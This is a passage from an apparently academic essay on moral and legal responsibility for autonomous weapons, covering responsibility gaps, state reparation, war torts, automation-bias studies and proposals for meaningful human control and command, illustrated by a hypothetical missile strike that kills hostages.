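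Simpson and Müller compare some technologies to a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a small share of patients. Nobody can tell from one patient's hallucinations whether the drug causes them more often than permitted. Likewise, nobody could tell from the deaths at the command post whether the missile's software was good enough. An army can't justify calling a strike an acceptable failure unless it counts its mistakes.

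### How common and how serious the gap is

Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases, one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon and for what follows from it. This seems right about the decision to deploy, but it does not fully answer Sparrow, because a person can be responsible for a sensible decision without being to blame for a freak accident that follows.

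*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual definition of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating problems of knowledge from problems of control is useful in practice because they have different remedies. Better reporting helps an officer who doesn't know about the hostages, while a receiver in the missile helps one who knows but can't act.

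Some philosophers think that responsibility gaps exist but are little cause for worry. People die in floods and rock falls without anyone being to blame, and if autonomous weapons saved many lives, it would be odd to reject them because nobody was to blame for a few of the remaining deaths. This argument is persuasive if the number of deaths falls. But unlike a flood, a missile strike begins with people who decided to use force and had time to prepare. If they know that nobody will have to answer for software errors, they have less reason to prevent those errors, so deaths may not fall.

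Often nobody is held responsible even when people make all the decisions, as they did in the Kabul strike of 2021. The Pentagon punished no one for the ten deaths. Autonomous weapons may make such outcomes more common.

### Four versions of the command-post case

The hostages die in all four of the following versions, but the people who could be blamed are different.

If the missile has no data link, the officer who reads the report at minute 45 can't do anything and isn't to blame. The commander who launched the missile knew it could not be called back. They deserve blame if the enemy regularly moved prisoners into its headquarters, or if they had a suitable missile with a link and chose this one without a good reason. Officials who bought the missile might be to blame if they left out the link only to save a little money, knowing that crews would fire it at buildings in cities. Their decision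 is easier to defend if the link would have been easy to jam or hack.

Perhaps none of them did anything wrong. But the missile made no choice in this version, so autonomy would not have created a gap in responsibility. Long-range weapons have always risked tragedies like this, and the captors would still deserve serious blame for putting the hostages in a military headquarters.

**An officer ignored a warning.** In this version, the missile has a communications link, and a duty officer receives the report of 40 hostages with 17 minutes left but does nothing. This is the easiest version to judge because the officer had both knowledge and control. How much blame the officer deserves depends on how reliable the report was. Suppose it was only an enemy announcement, which in the earlier example was true about 21% of the time. The expected number of deaths is then a little over eight, below the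 commander's limit of ten, so continuing was not clearly disproportionate on that information. But the officer could have made the missile circle for ten minutes while someone checked, and deserves blame for not doing so.

If the officer had 200 other alerts on the screen, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the alert system or decided how many people would be on duty. At Minab, officials reportedly ignored repeated warnings about old intelligence for the sake of speed. If that is true, the people who set the pace of work share responsibility with those who ignored the warnings.

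**The software misclassified the hostages.** In the last 42 seconds, the camera records guards and hostages at the door. The software is supposed to break off the attack if it detects civilians, but it labels everyone near a rifle as a soldier. The developers are to blame if they never tested the program on mixed groups, or if they found the weakness and didn't disclose it. Sparrow accepts that responsibility passes to the users once the manufacturer has clearly disclosed a limitation. A commander would therefore be to blame for relying on the program at a site where prisoners were likely, after reading that it confuses prisoners with guards.

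But suppose the developers tested the software thoroughly, including on cases with prisoners, and the failure came from an odd combination of low sun and reflective jackets. Of the four versions, this is the best candidate for a responsibility gap. Even here, a person chose the building, and the software only failed to stop the attack. The gap would be wider if the software had chosen the building itself.

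The responsibility gap would also be hard to sustain. After the first such failure, the army knows about the problem, or ought to. A commander who keeps using the same software at similar sites can no longer call the mistake unforeseeable. Matthias's worry about learning machines has a similar answer in many cases. If a missile's software changes itself between missions, whoever allowed this without new tests can be asked to justify that decision.

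But commanders can't always get the knowledge they need. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, commanders must now take responsibility, sometimes within 90 seconds, for AI target recommendations that they did not build or review and can't fully audit. The people who created those conditions should bear most of the blame for a mistake made under them.

The commander has ordered the missile to continue if the link is lost. The link fails at minute 38, the hostages arrive at minute 40, and the missile continues as instructed. The commander, rather than the missile, made that decision before launch, knowing that the rule would apply precisely when nobody could send new information.

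Whether it was wrong to let the weapon continue after its link failed depends on the risk. If there was a 1% chance that the enemy would then bring in 40 hostages, the expected number of deaths was 0.4, and the rule may have been reasonable for an important target. If the enemy did this half the time, the expected number was 20 and the rule was indefensible. A commander who never checked the setting would be to blame for carelessness. The manufacturer would share the blame if it had made "continue" the default and not mentioned this in the manual.

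### Criminal guilt

Moral blame can come in small amounts, but a criminal conviction requires proof that a particular person committed a particular crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the prosecution must show that a commander or programmer helped cause an unlawful attack and did so with intent, knowledge or recklessness. This mental element, often called *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"), is difficult to prove when a weapon behaves unpredictably.

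A person who deliberately programs a drone to kill civilians is clearly responsible, because the drone is then a tool, like a rifle. The law also has doctrines for people who commit crimes through others. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses work by the legal scholar Neha Jain and suggests that these doctrines could close some gaps in responsibility. They seem most useful when someone intended the crime, and less useful for accidents.

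The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The command post was a lawful target, so this would be the most likely charge, but it would be hard to prove in any of the four versions. With no data link, the commander did not know about the hostages at launch, and when the software misclassified them, no person knew about them.

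The officer who ignored the warning faces the greatest legal risk, but prosecuting them for a war crime would be difficult. They learned about the hostages after the launch, so the prosecution would have to argue that "launching" an attack includes knowingly letting it continue. Also, an officer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of hostages doesn't know that they are there. Failing to take the precautions required by Article 57 breaches the law of war, but it isn't by itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. The officer may still be punished under national military law for neglecting their duty.

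The commander who ordered the missile to continue without a link deliberately took a risk. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the ICTY's appeals judges held that a person who gives an order is guilty of a resulting crime only if they were aware of a substantial likelihood that it would follow. Knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough. A 1% chance would not meet that standard, but a 50% chance probably would.

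### Command responsibility

Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, describe command responsibility as a commander's criminal liability for foreseeable violations by subordinates, even if the commander did not share their guilty state of mind. They argue that the doctrine will have to change as armies adopt AI.

Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues against treating a missile as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility, because the doctrine depends on a relationship between people and a commander's control over a soldier is different from control over a weapon. A commander is supposed to train soldiers, give them orders and punish them if they commit crimes, and little of this makes sense for a missile. The commander's liability also depends on a crime by the subordinate, and a missile can't commit one because it can't have a guilty mind.

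The doctrine could apply to the people around the missile. If the duty officer's decision to ignore the warning was a crime, the officer's superior might be liable for knowing that staff ignored such warnings and doing nothing. If the officer was only careless, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for.

Another difficulty is the knowledge required for liability. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes. The ICTY's standard was harder to meet. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on cyber weapons, that the Blaškić appeal judges rejected a negligence standard and required information that actually put the commander on notice. Knowing what a system can do may therefore not be enough. Malik and colleagues add that a system acting at machine speed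 may give no warning before the harm occurs, and that the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do.

### Why a state may owe reparation when nobody is guilty

States have a separate responsibility under international law. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation, which may mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or acknowledging the wrong. The conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, so, as Malik and colleagues point out, there is no need to ask who or what carried out the final action. The much stricter test of "effective control", which the International Court of Justice used in a case brought by Nicaragua, applies to armed groups and others outside the state.

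A state can owe reparation even if no individual has committed a crime. Criminal law punishes people, so it would be unjust to convict someone who lacked a guilty mind. Reparation repairs a wrong without imprisoning anyone, so the state's failure to meet its obligation is enough unless the particular rule requires intent.

A state can also be responsible for failures that no single person caused. In the earlier example, the warning about the hostages had only a 59% chance of getting through the five steps between the observer and the missile, although no single step was especially unreliable. It would be hard to convict anyone in that chain. But the state ran a headquarters that failed to pass on about four in ten urgent warnings, which could well breach its duty to take feasible precautions.

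There is also a moral reason for this arrangement. The state chose the weapon, gained the military advantage and can spread the cost among its taxpayers, which the hostages' families can't do. Simpson and Müller similarly say that the manufacturer of the malaria drug may owe compensation to a patient who suffers side effects, even if it was right to sell the drug.

State responsibility still requires a breach. If the hostages' arrival was unforeseeable and the attacker took every feasible precaution, the strike was lawful and the state owes nothing under these rules. Even after a breach, reparation claims are usually between states, and victims often have no court in which to sue. In a master's thesis in law, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Victims’ Rights*, Rinaudo (2026) finds that autonomous weapons risk making it harder for victims to obtain the investigations and remedies they are owed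 under human rights law.

States sometimes pay without accepting any legal duty to do so. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon offered condolence payments to the victims' family although it had found no violation of law. Such payments can help, but the state decides whether to pay and how much.

### War torts

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a more demanding system of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible must pay compensation. Under her proposal, states would pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, without proof that any individual intended them. She has since extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, so that families could claim compensation even if the attacker had taken reasonable care.

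The wider version would settle the compensation question in all four versions of the command-post case. It would also give states a financial reason to build safer weapons. Suppose 1,000 missiles kill 100 civilians by mistake, and the state must pay $1 million for each death. That adds $100,000 to the cost of each missile. A $30,000 receiver that prevented half the deaths would save $50,000 per missile in compensation, so it would be worth fitting on financial grounds alone.

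A rich state might treat the payments as part of the price of war, since at these rates compensation would add less than 3% to the cost of a Tomahawk. Payments also don't identify a reckless commander, so war torts would have to exist alongside criminal law. States that fight often would pay the most, so they are unlikely to agree to the scheme soon.

It is harder to decide who should compensate the hostages' families, because the captors put the hostages in the building. If the attacker always had to pay in full, captors could use hostages to impose costs on it, but if it paid nothing, the families would suffer for the captors' crime. It might be fairer for the attacker to pay the families and then claim some of the money back from the captors' side, although it would probably have trouble collecting.

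### Finding out who decided

Blame and compensation are impossible if nobody can establish what happened. Filler notes that software can record what information was available and which options were rejected, often more objectively than people remember. He distinguishes this traceability from accountability, because a record is only evidence and someone still has to use it to hold a person to account. In the command-post case, a log showing that the duty officer opened the report at minute 46 would be much better evidence than the officer's memory.

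The army usually owns the log and can keep it secret. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The body could question the people who reviewed the decision and publish a censored summary. They found that at most one of the six oversight bodies they examined could lawfully receive such a notification today. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude particular operations that are still under way.

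A similar rule for missiles would come far too late to save anyone during a 62-minute flight, but it could let legislators discover that crews routinely choose "continue if the link is lost" and ask why before the next launch.

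## How delegation changes the behaviour of the people involved

An army can make an officer responsible for a missile, but the officer may still not check what the missile is doing. People often behave differently when they share work with a machine or colleagues.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the command-post case, an operator might notice people at the door but let the missile continue because the software still rates the building as a valid target.

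Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less responsible when many people share a task. An analyst who reads that there are hostages at the target may assume that the launch crew already knows, while the crew assumes that headquarters would have called if anything had changed. Modern targeting makes this more likely because, as *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* points out, the work is spread across many locations and networked systems.

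Moral distance is the tendency to be less troubled by harm when the victims are far away, out of sight or visible only as symbols on a screen. A crew 900 km from the command post may find it easier to fire at a set of coordinates than at a person they can see.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the system's makers and the organisation that uses it, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

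### Advice from a robot that was guessing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people follow unreliable advice in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images in quick succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the symbol. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

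When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67% of the time in the second, an online version with 423 people. Across these disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second, where they ended up doing worse than guessing. Across all trials, accuracy fell by roughly half as much, because the robot agreed about half the time and people then almost always kept their answer.

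Participants never learned which answers were right, so they had no way to discover that the robot was guessing. In the online experiment, they rated it as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a good reason to change answers they were unsure of. The results therefore show that people place a lot of trust in an unfamiliar machine, but not that they would keep following it after seeing it make mistakes.

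Participants still used some judgement of their own. They were more likely to keep an answer when they felt confident about it, and less likely to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police.

### Civilians and cadets compared

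*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could change their answer after receiving advice, sometimes wrong, that they believed came from an AI program or a human analyst.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The figure was 25% among people with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

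That is plausible, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, hardly better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

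Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The civilians had answered three years earlier, and the cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice questions right compared with the civilians' 52%. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when they read that it was still in training. Whether the adviser was a person or a program made almost no difference.

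Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it. Cadets and civilians scored almost the same on this measure, at 44.4% and 45.1%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the number of rounds counted suggests that they include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

### Moral advice and the feeling of responsibility

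Weighing lives may have no right answer, unlike identifying an aircraft. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 US military cadets who spent three months in command exercises, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The cadets then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

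The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, including 49% of those advised by a robot and 48% of those advised by a person. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

The robot seems to have persuaded cadets because it was an adviser, not because it was a machine, so this isn't automation bias in the narrow sense. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because someone asked them again. Still, it is worrying that so many reversed their answers to a question about millions of lives when the advice contained no new facts.

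Advice can also affect how responsible people feel. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be at risk. The AI's behaviour influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, rose in the morally difficult trials.

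Researchers often measure people's sense of agency indirectly by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to judge the interval as shorter when they acted freely. Caspar, a neuroscientist, used this method with civilians and officer cadets who gave a victim mild electric shocks, either by choice or under orders. The participants' sense of agency was lower under orders, so a chain of command can weaken it even when no machine is involved.

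It is hard to infer from these studies how carefully someone will supervise a missile, because that may depend on habit and tiredness as well as on how responsible the person feels. An officer who feels fully responsible may still be too tired to notice the hostages.

### Watching a weapon after launch

All the experiments with machine advice tested decisions before a strike or choices in an imaginary war. No participants had to supervise a weapon after launch and stop it if the facts changed, and experiments that test this are scarce.

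People supervising a missile probably make different mistakes from people taking advice. Changing a correct answer because of bad advice is an error of commission. A supervisor is more likely to make an error of omission, such as not looking closely at the video because the software has raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues say their experiment could not measure errors of omission.

One review found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This makes an accurate missile difficult to supervise, because an operator who has watched 99 correct strikes has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. *Diffused responsibility*, an article about medical software, describes a hypothetical doctor who disagrees with a program's recommendation but follows it because the program has always been right before.

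Automation bias can remove much of the benefit of adding a person. In the earlier example of 1,000 missiles, the software failed to stop 20 wrongful strikes. Suppose an operator would notice something wrong in 12 of those cases. If the operator always acted, eight wrongful strikes would remain. But if the operator deferred to the software in two-thirds of those 12 cases, as people did in Holbrook's online experiment, they would stop only four strikes, leaving 16. Two-thirds may well be too high for trained crews, but the example shows why an army can't treat the operator and the software as independent checks.

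The best-known real cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and, later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn, citing the British defence ministry's accident summary among other sources, partly blame failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings contributed.

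The crews' presence did not prevent either accident. The accidents are evidence about supervising a fast automated weapon, but not direct evidence about reassessing a target in flight, because the crews' main chance to prevent them came before launch. The practice of relying on automated settings also matters when deciding whom to blame, because a crew that follows its organisation's normal practice may show automation bias, but the organisation shows it too.

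Crews can also make the opposite mistake of distrusting a machine that is right, which can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling crews to trust their machines more might have saved the airliner, but it would have been bad advice for the Patriot crews. Crews need some way to tell when the machine is wrong, such as an independent source of information and enough time to consult it.

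Supervisors may have even less time in future. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses armed drones that would fly alongside a piloted aircraft, and warns that the people supervising them may not keep up with the information from the AI. One proposal is to enhance the pilots' mental abilities, but the article's subtitle warns against this.

### How fear of blame affects operators

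Suppose ten missiles reach their targets at the same moment, and one operator must watch all ten videos and call off any strike that endangers civilians. On the earlier figures, the operator has 35 seconds between first seeing a target and the last moment the missile can turn away. If the operator needs 12 seconds per missile to spot a problem, decide and send an order, they can deal with two missiles but will be one second too late for the third.

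If the eighth missile kills a group of hostages, an investigator will find that the operator had the video and an abort button and didn't press it. The operator would be in Elish's moral crumple zone. Most of the blame should go to whoever decided that one person could supervise ten missiles, but the operator is easier to identify, because the log records their name and the earlier decision may have been made years ago across several committees.

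Fear of this kind of blame can change what operators do. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for inaction than for equally harmful action. Once a missile is in flight, letting it continue counts as inaction. If the operator does nothing and the hostages die, the operator can say that the commander ordered the strike, whereas if the operator diverts the missile and it kills a farmer, that death follows from the operator's own order. An operator who worries mainly about blame therefore has a reason to let the strike go ahead, even when diverting it would save many lives.

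People may judge machines differently from humans. Tossell and colleagues review research in which people blamed humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction, although the difference shrank when robots looked or behaved more like people. In a case similar to the one here, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people to judge a human pilot, a drone or an AI that either launched a strike that might kill a child or cancelled it and risked a terrorist attack. If the general pattern applies to missiles, the public would especially blame software that failed to call off a strike. That might encourage manufacturers to make their software cautious, unless people blamed the operator instead.

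Commanders may also delegate to avoid blame. Tontrup and Sprigman note in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* that people often hand selfish decisions to someone else to lessen their moral responsibility. Their experiment tests whether people do the same with AI when dividing $10 between themselves and a stranger. A commander's decision has far higher stakes and more witnesses, so even a clear result from the experiment would be weak evidence of how commanders behave in war.

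### Does moral judgement weaken without practice?

The effects described so far could occur on an operator's first day. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, makes the more ambitious claim that military AI gradually makes people worse at moral judgement. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in the 1950s that people feel "Promethean shame" at being slower and less perfect than the machines they build.

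Schwarz's argument is roughly that people who feel inferior to machines start to judge their own decisions by the machines' standards, such as speed and efficiency. They pay less attention to anything the machine can't turn into data, and they welcome the chance to hand over a painful decision. As a result, they become less able to make such decisions themselves, which she calls "de-skilling".

Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that keeping a person involved doesn't solve this problem. The person can't think as fast as the system, may not understand how it reached its answer and has too little time to deliberate. Schwarz rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral tool that leaves its user's aims and values unchanged.

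Suppose an officer has approved 500 strikes from a screen that shows a predicted number of civilian deaths and a green or red light for each target. At minute 45, an unconfirmed report comes in that hostages are in the command post, and the screen has no number for them. If Schwarz is right, the officer will be worse at judging what to do than someone who has had to think through each strike.

The worry is reasonable, because people lose many other skills when they stop using them. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, an editorial on research into people and autonomous systems, lists skill decay as a possible harm of these systems. But the experiments above can't establish that moral skill decays, because most tested people only once and none measured the quality of their moral judgement before and after long use of a machine. The cadets who spent three months with an adviser still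 explained their choices in terms of outcomes, duties to protect people and personal values. This is slight evidence that they were still reasoning morally, but it doesn't show that they judged well.

A better test would follow two groups of officers for a year, one with a targeting program and one without, and then give both the same difficult cases without any software. But the result would depend on what work the group without the program did, because staff who copy coordinates from a list get little practice in moral judgement, whether or not AI produced the list.

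Nathan Wood is more hopeful in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025). He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what their users want, from "will-offloading" systems, to which users hand over their judgement, and argues that even an unsupervised weapon can be will-extending. For example, a commander who has thought carefully about hostages could program a missile to turn away if it detects people being led into the target. The software would then carry out the commander's moral judgement. The commander would be offloading that judgement if they instead used the software to determine how many hostages were too many.

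The distinction is useful, but the same missile could move from one kind to the other without any change to its software. For example, the first commander chooses the settings after careful thought, but a successor ten years later may accept them as defaults without reading them.

### How distance and records can help

Distance from the victims also protects an officer from danger, and so from much of the fear and anger that can make soldiers shoot too soon. Unlike the Vincennes crew, an officer at headquarters can calmly wait for a second report before deciding whether to hit the command post. Physical distance could therefore improve decisions, provided that the officer gets good information and has few other missiles to watch.

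Moral distance is not the same as physical distance. A drone operator thousands of kilometres away may watch a family for hours, while an artillery crew 20 km away may never see the people its shells kill. Seeing people clearly gives the operator a chance to notice a child, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the long surveillance before the Kabul strike showed.

Remote and automated warfare may also harm the soldiers involved. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, experts worried that soldiers who work with AI could become passive parts of the decision system, and they linked the resulting alienation to post-traumatic stress. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but it is a reason not to assume that soldiers find it easy to live with killing from a distance.

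Logs make it easier to assign blame fairly, because they are better evidence than memory. People who know that a log records who opened a warning may also be less likely to assume that someone else will deal with it.

A log that records only the operator's actions could make the operator an easier scapegoat. Investigators also need to know what the software displayed, how many other alerts were waiting and who chose the settings. Without that information, they could easily mistake an impossible workload for negligence.

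Logs can also encourage automation bias. If an officer overrides the software and is wrong, the log shows that the officer rejected its recommendation, whereas an officer who follows it and is wrong can blame the software. Following the software may therefore be safer for the officer's career, even when the officer has good reason to think there are hostages inside the target.

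## Keeping human control after launch

An officer can override a weapon only while it still accepts commands. After that, control depends on whether the weapon already does what people would want. "Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon to answer for what it does. Diplomats have debated the phrase for more than a decade without agreeing on how much control it requires.

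### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires the system's results to be traceable to at least one of those people, who must have understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for its effects.

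The system includes the people and equipment around the weapon. In the command-post case, the commander has a reason to destroy the post and a reason not to kill 40 hostages in doing so. The missile's course fits both reasons until the hostages arrive at minute 40. After that, a missile that only matches the building's outline fails the tracking condition, even though every part works as designed. If the missile has a working data link and an officer reads the report at minute 45, the missile and headquarters together can still respond to the hostages' arrival.

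Software that recognised the hostages and turned the missile away would therefore satisfy tracking, even if no person intervened. An operator with an abort button might not satisfy it if they had ten videos to watch.

A system can meet either the tracking or the tracing condition and fail the other. If the missile has no link, the hostages' deaths can be traced to a commander who knew that nobody could recall it, so tracing is met but tracking is not. Suppose instead that a learned program turns the missile away from the hostages, but nobody at headquarters or the manufacturer knows what it was responding to. The hostages survive, but tracing fails because nobody understood the missile well enough to have predicted the turn.

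The two conditions do not specify whose reasons count. One officer would accept 10 civilian deaths in a strike on the command post and another would accept 30, and engineers could build a missile that followed either limit. A strike under meaningful human control is a person's decision, but it can still be the wrong one.

### What each kind of control prevents

| Control | Failure it prevents | Main cost | When it would not save the hostages |
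|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | A strike on facts nobody has checked recently | Lost strikes when the link fails | Nobody reports them |
| A person supervises and can abort | A strike that the supervisor can tell is wrong | A link and enough alert staff | The link fails before the report arrives |
| Limits on time, area and type of target | Encounters the crew did not plan for | Shorter reach and more launches | They arrive while the missile is within its limits |
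| Automatic self-neutralization | A weapon that stays dangerous after its task should have ended | Lost weapons and falling debris | The missile is on course and on time |

Approval and supervision both put a person in front of a screen, but if that person gives no order, a weapon that needs approval turns away, while a supervised weapon continues.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 missiles are heading for targets the army should not strike, and that 400 lose contact. On average, 20 of the 50 will be among those 400. If every strike needs approval, the loss of contact prevents those 20 wrongful strikes, but it also prevents 380 lawful ones. Under supervision, all 400 strikes go ahead and nobody can stop them. Requiring approval protects civilians better, but it gives the enemy a strong reason to invest in jamming.

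In the command-post case, the army could require a new order for the missile to continue once it is 50 km away, about three and a half minutes before impact. The officer who had read the report would withhold the order. The missile would also turn away if its link had failed at minute 38, so this rule would save the hostages in two of the four versions described earlier. But the approval adds little if the person giving it has received no new information since launch.

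Limits on a weapon's search time and area reduce mistakes even if nobody is monitoring it. Suppose a drone is searching for missile launchers and its software would mistake some lorries for launchers. If those lorries appear evenly across the area and over time, the expected number of mistakes is proportional to the area multiplied by the duration of the search. With a quarter of the area and half the time, the drone would make an eighth as many mistakes on average. It would also find fewer launchers, and an enemy who worked out the limits could park launchers just outside them.

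Self-neutralization means a weapon disarms or destroys itself without an order, for example when a timer runs out. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already requires something similar for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Such a rule would help with a drone that finds no target and comes down in a field with a live warhead, but not with the hostages, because a missile with a 62-minute flight might carry a timer set for 65 minutes.

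### How a shorter active period can replace a data link

A data link lets people correct a decision after launch. Limiting how long the weapon stays active leaves less time for that decision to become wrong, and this limit still works if the enemy jams the link.

Suppose a drone circles for six hours before it strikes a building that the crew checked at launch. In the earlier model of a fast-changing war, the building's status has a 10% chance of changing each hour, so after six hours there is a 47% chance that the crew's information is wrong. If the drone has a link and 59% of warnings get through, as in the earlier chain of five steps, the risk falls to about 19%. A drone without a link has the same risk if it must strike within two hours, and a 5% risk if it must strike within half an hour.

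The shorter period also has drawbacks. Covering the same six hours would take 12 half-hour flights, with a fresh check of the target before each. Shortening the period also does not correct information that was wrong before launch, as at Minab.

The crew could fire at the command post from 150 km away instead of 900 km. The flight would take a little over ten minutes, so they would launch at about minute 52 to hit the building at the same moment. The officer, who reads about the hostages at minute 45, could telephone the crew and tell them not to fire. But the crew would have to bring the launcher within 150 km of the enemy, where they might be killed.

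A faster missile would let its operators stay at a distance. At 1,700 metres a second, about five times the speed of sound, it would cover 900 km in roughly nine minutes. However, a sensor that can make out the target building from 10 km would have only about six seconds to provide information before impact, so this missile would depend even more than a slower one on a good check before launch.

### Supervision in name only

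In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and conclude that most definitions of meaningful human control share four features. Operators need training and clear information. They need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon has to be predictable, which takes good design and extensive testing. Rules on accountability have to cover the weapon from its design to its retirement.

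A nominal supervisor may have an abort button but too little time or information to use it well. An operator with ten missiles arriving together might have time to intervene in only two of them. Another operator might have plenty of time but see only a green light beside each target, and automation bias would probably lead them to accept it.

People supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons, but the record of these weapons is still not very reassuring. The ICRC notes that many are fixed in place, and that armies mostly use them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. A sailor supervising a ship's defences against incoming missiles, for example, rarely has to watch for civilians.

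Nominal supervision can lead to more wrongful strikes if commanders rely on it. Suppose an army doubles the time its drones may search because an operator is now watching, and this doubles the number of mistakes. If the operator catches only one mistake in ten, the drones will make 1.8 times as many wrongful strikes as before. An army could test its operators by adding simulated civilians to exercises without warning and counting how many strikes the operators stop in time.

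### The case for meaningful human command

Hepworth and his co-authors think that control is the wrong goal. They define control as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene, and argue that this gives up much of the speed that armies want from autonomy. Control also fails when the enemy cuts the link. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander decides before the mission what the machine should achieve, why, and within what limits, and the machine works out how.

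One model for human control after launch is mission command, which began in the Prussian army and which NATO now endorses. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and trusts them to adapt when the plan fails. The researcher Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" to this debate in 2023, instead compared a commander's instructions to an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't speak for themselves.

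Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional rescue. An unmanned ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report any deviation that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which cannot get through because the vehicle is in a dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives.

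The proposal has strengths. Sometimes nobody can reach a weapon, so somebody has to decide beforehand what it should do. A commander who thinks hard about hostages and orders the missile to turn out to sea if its link fails does more to protect them than a tired operator with an abort button. This meets both conditions, because the missile's behaviour tracks the commander's reasons and can be traced back to the commander.

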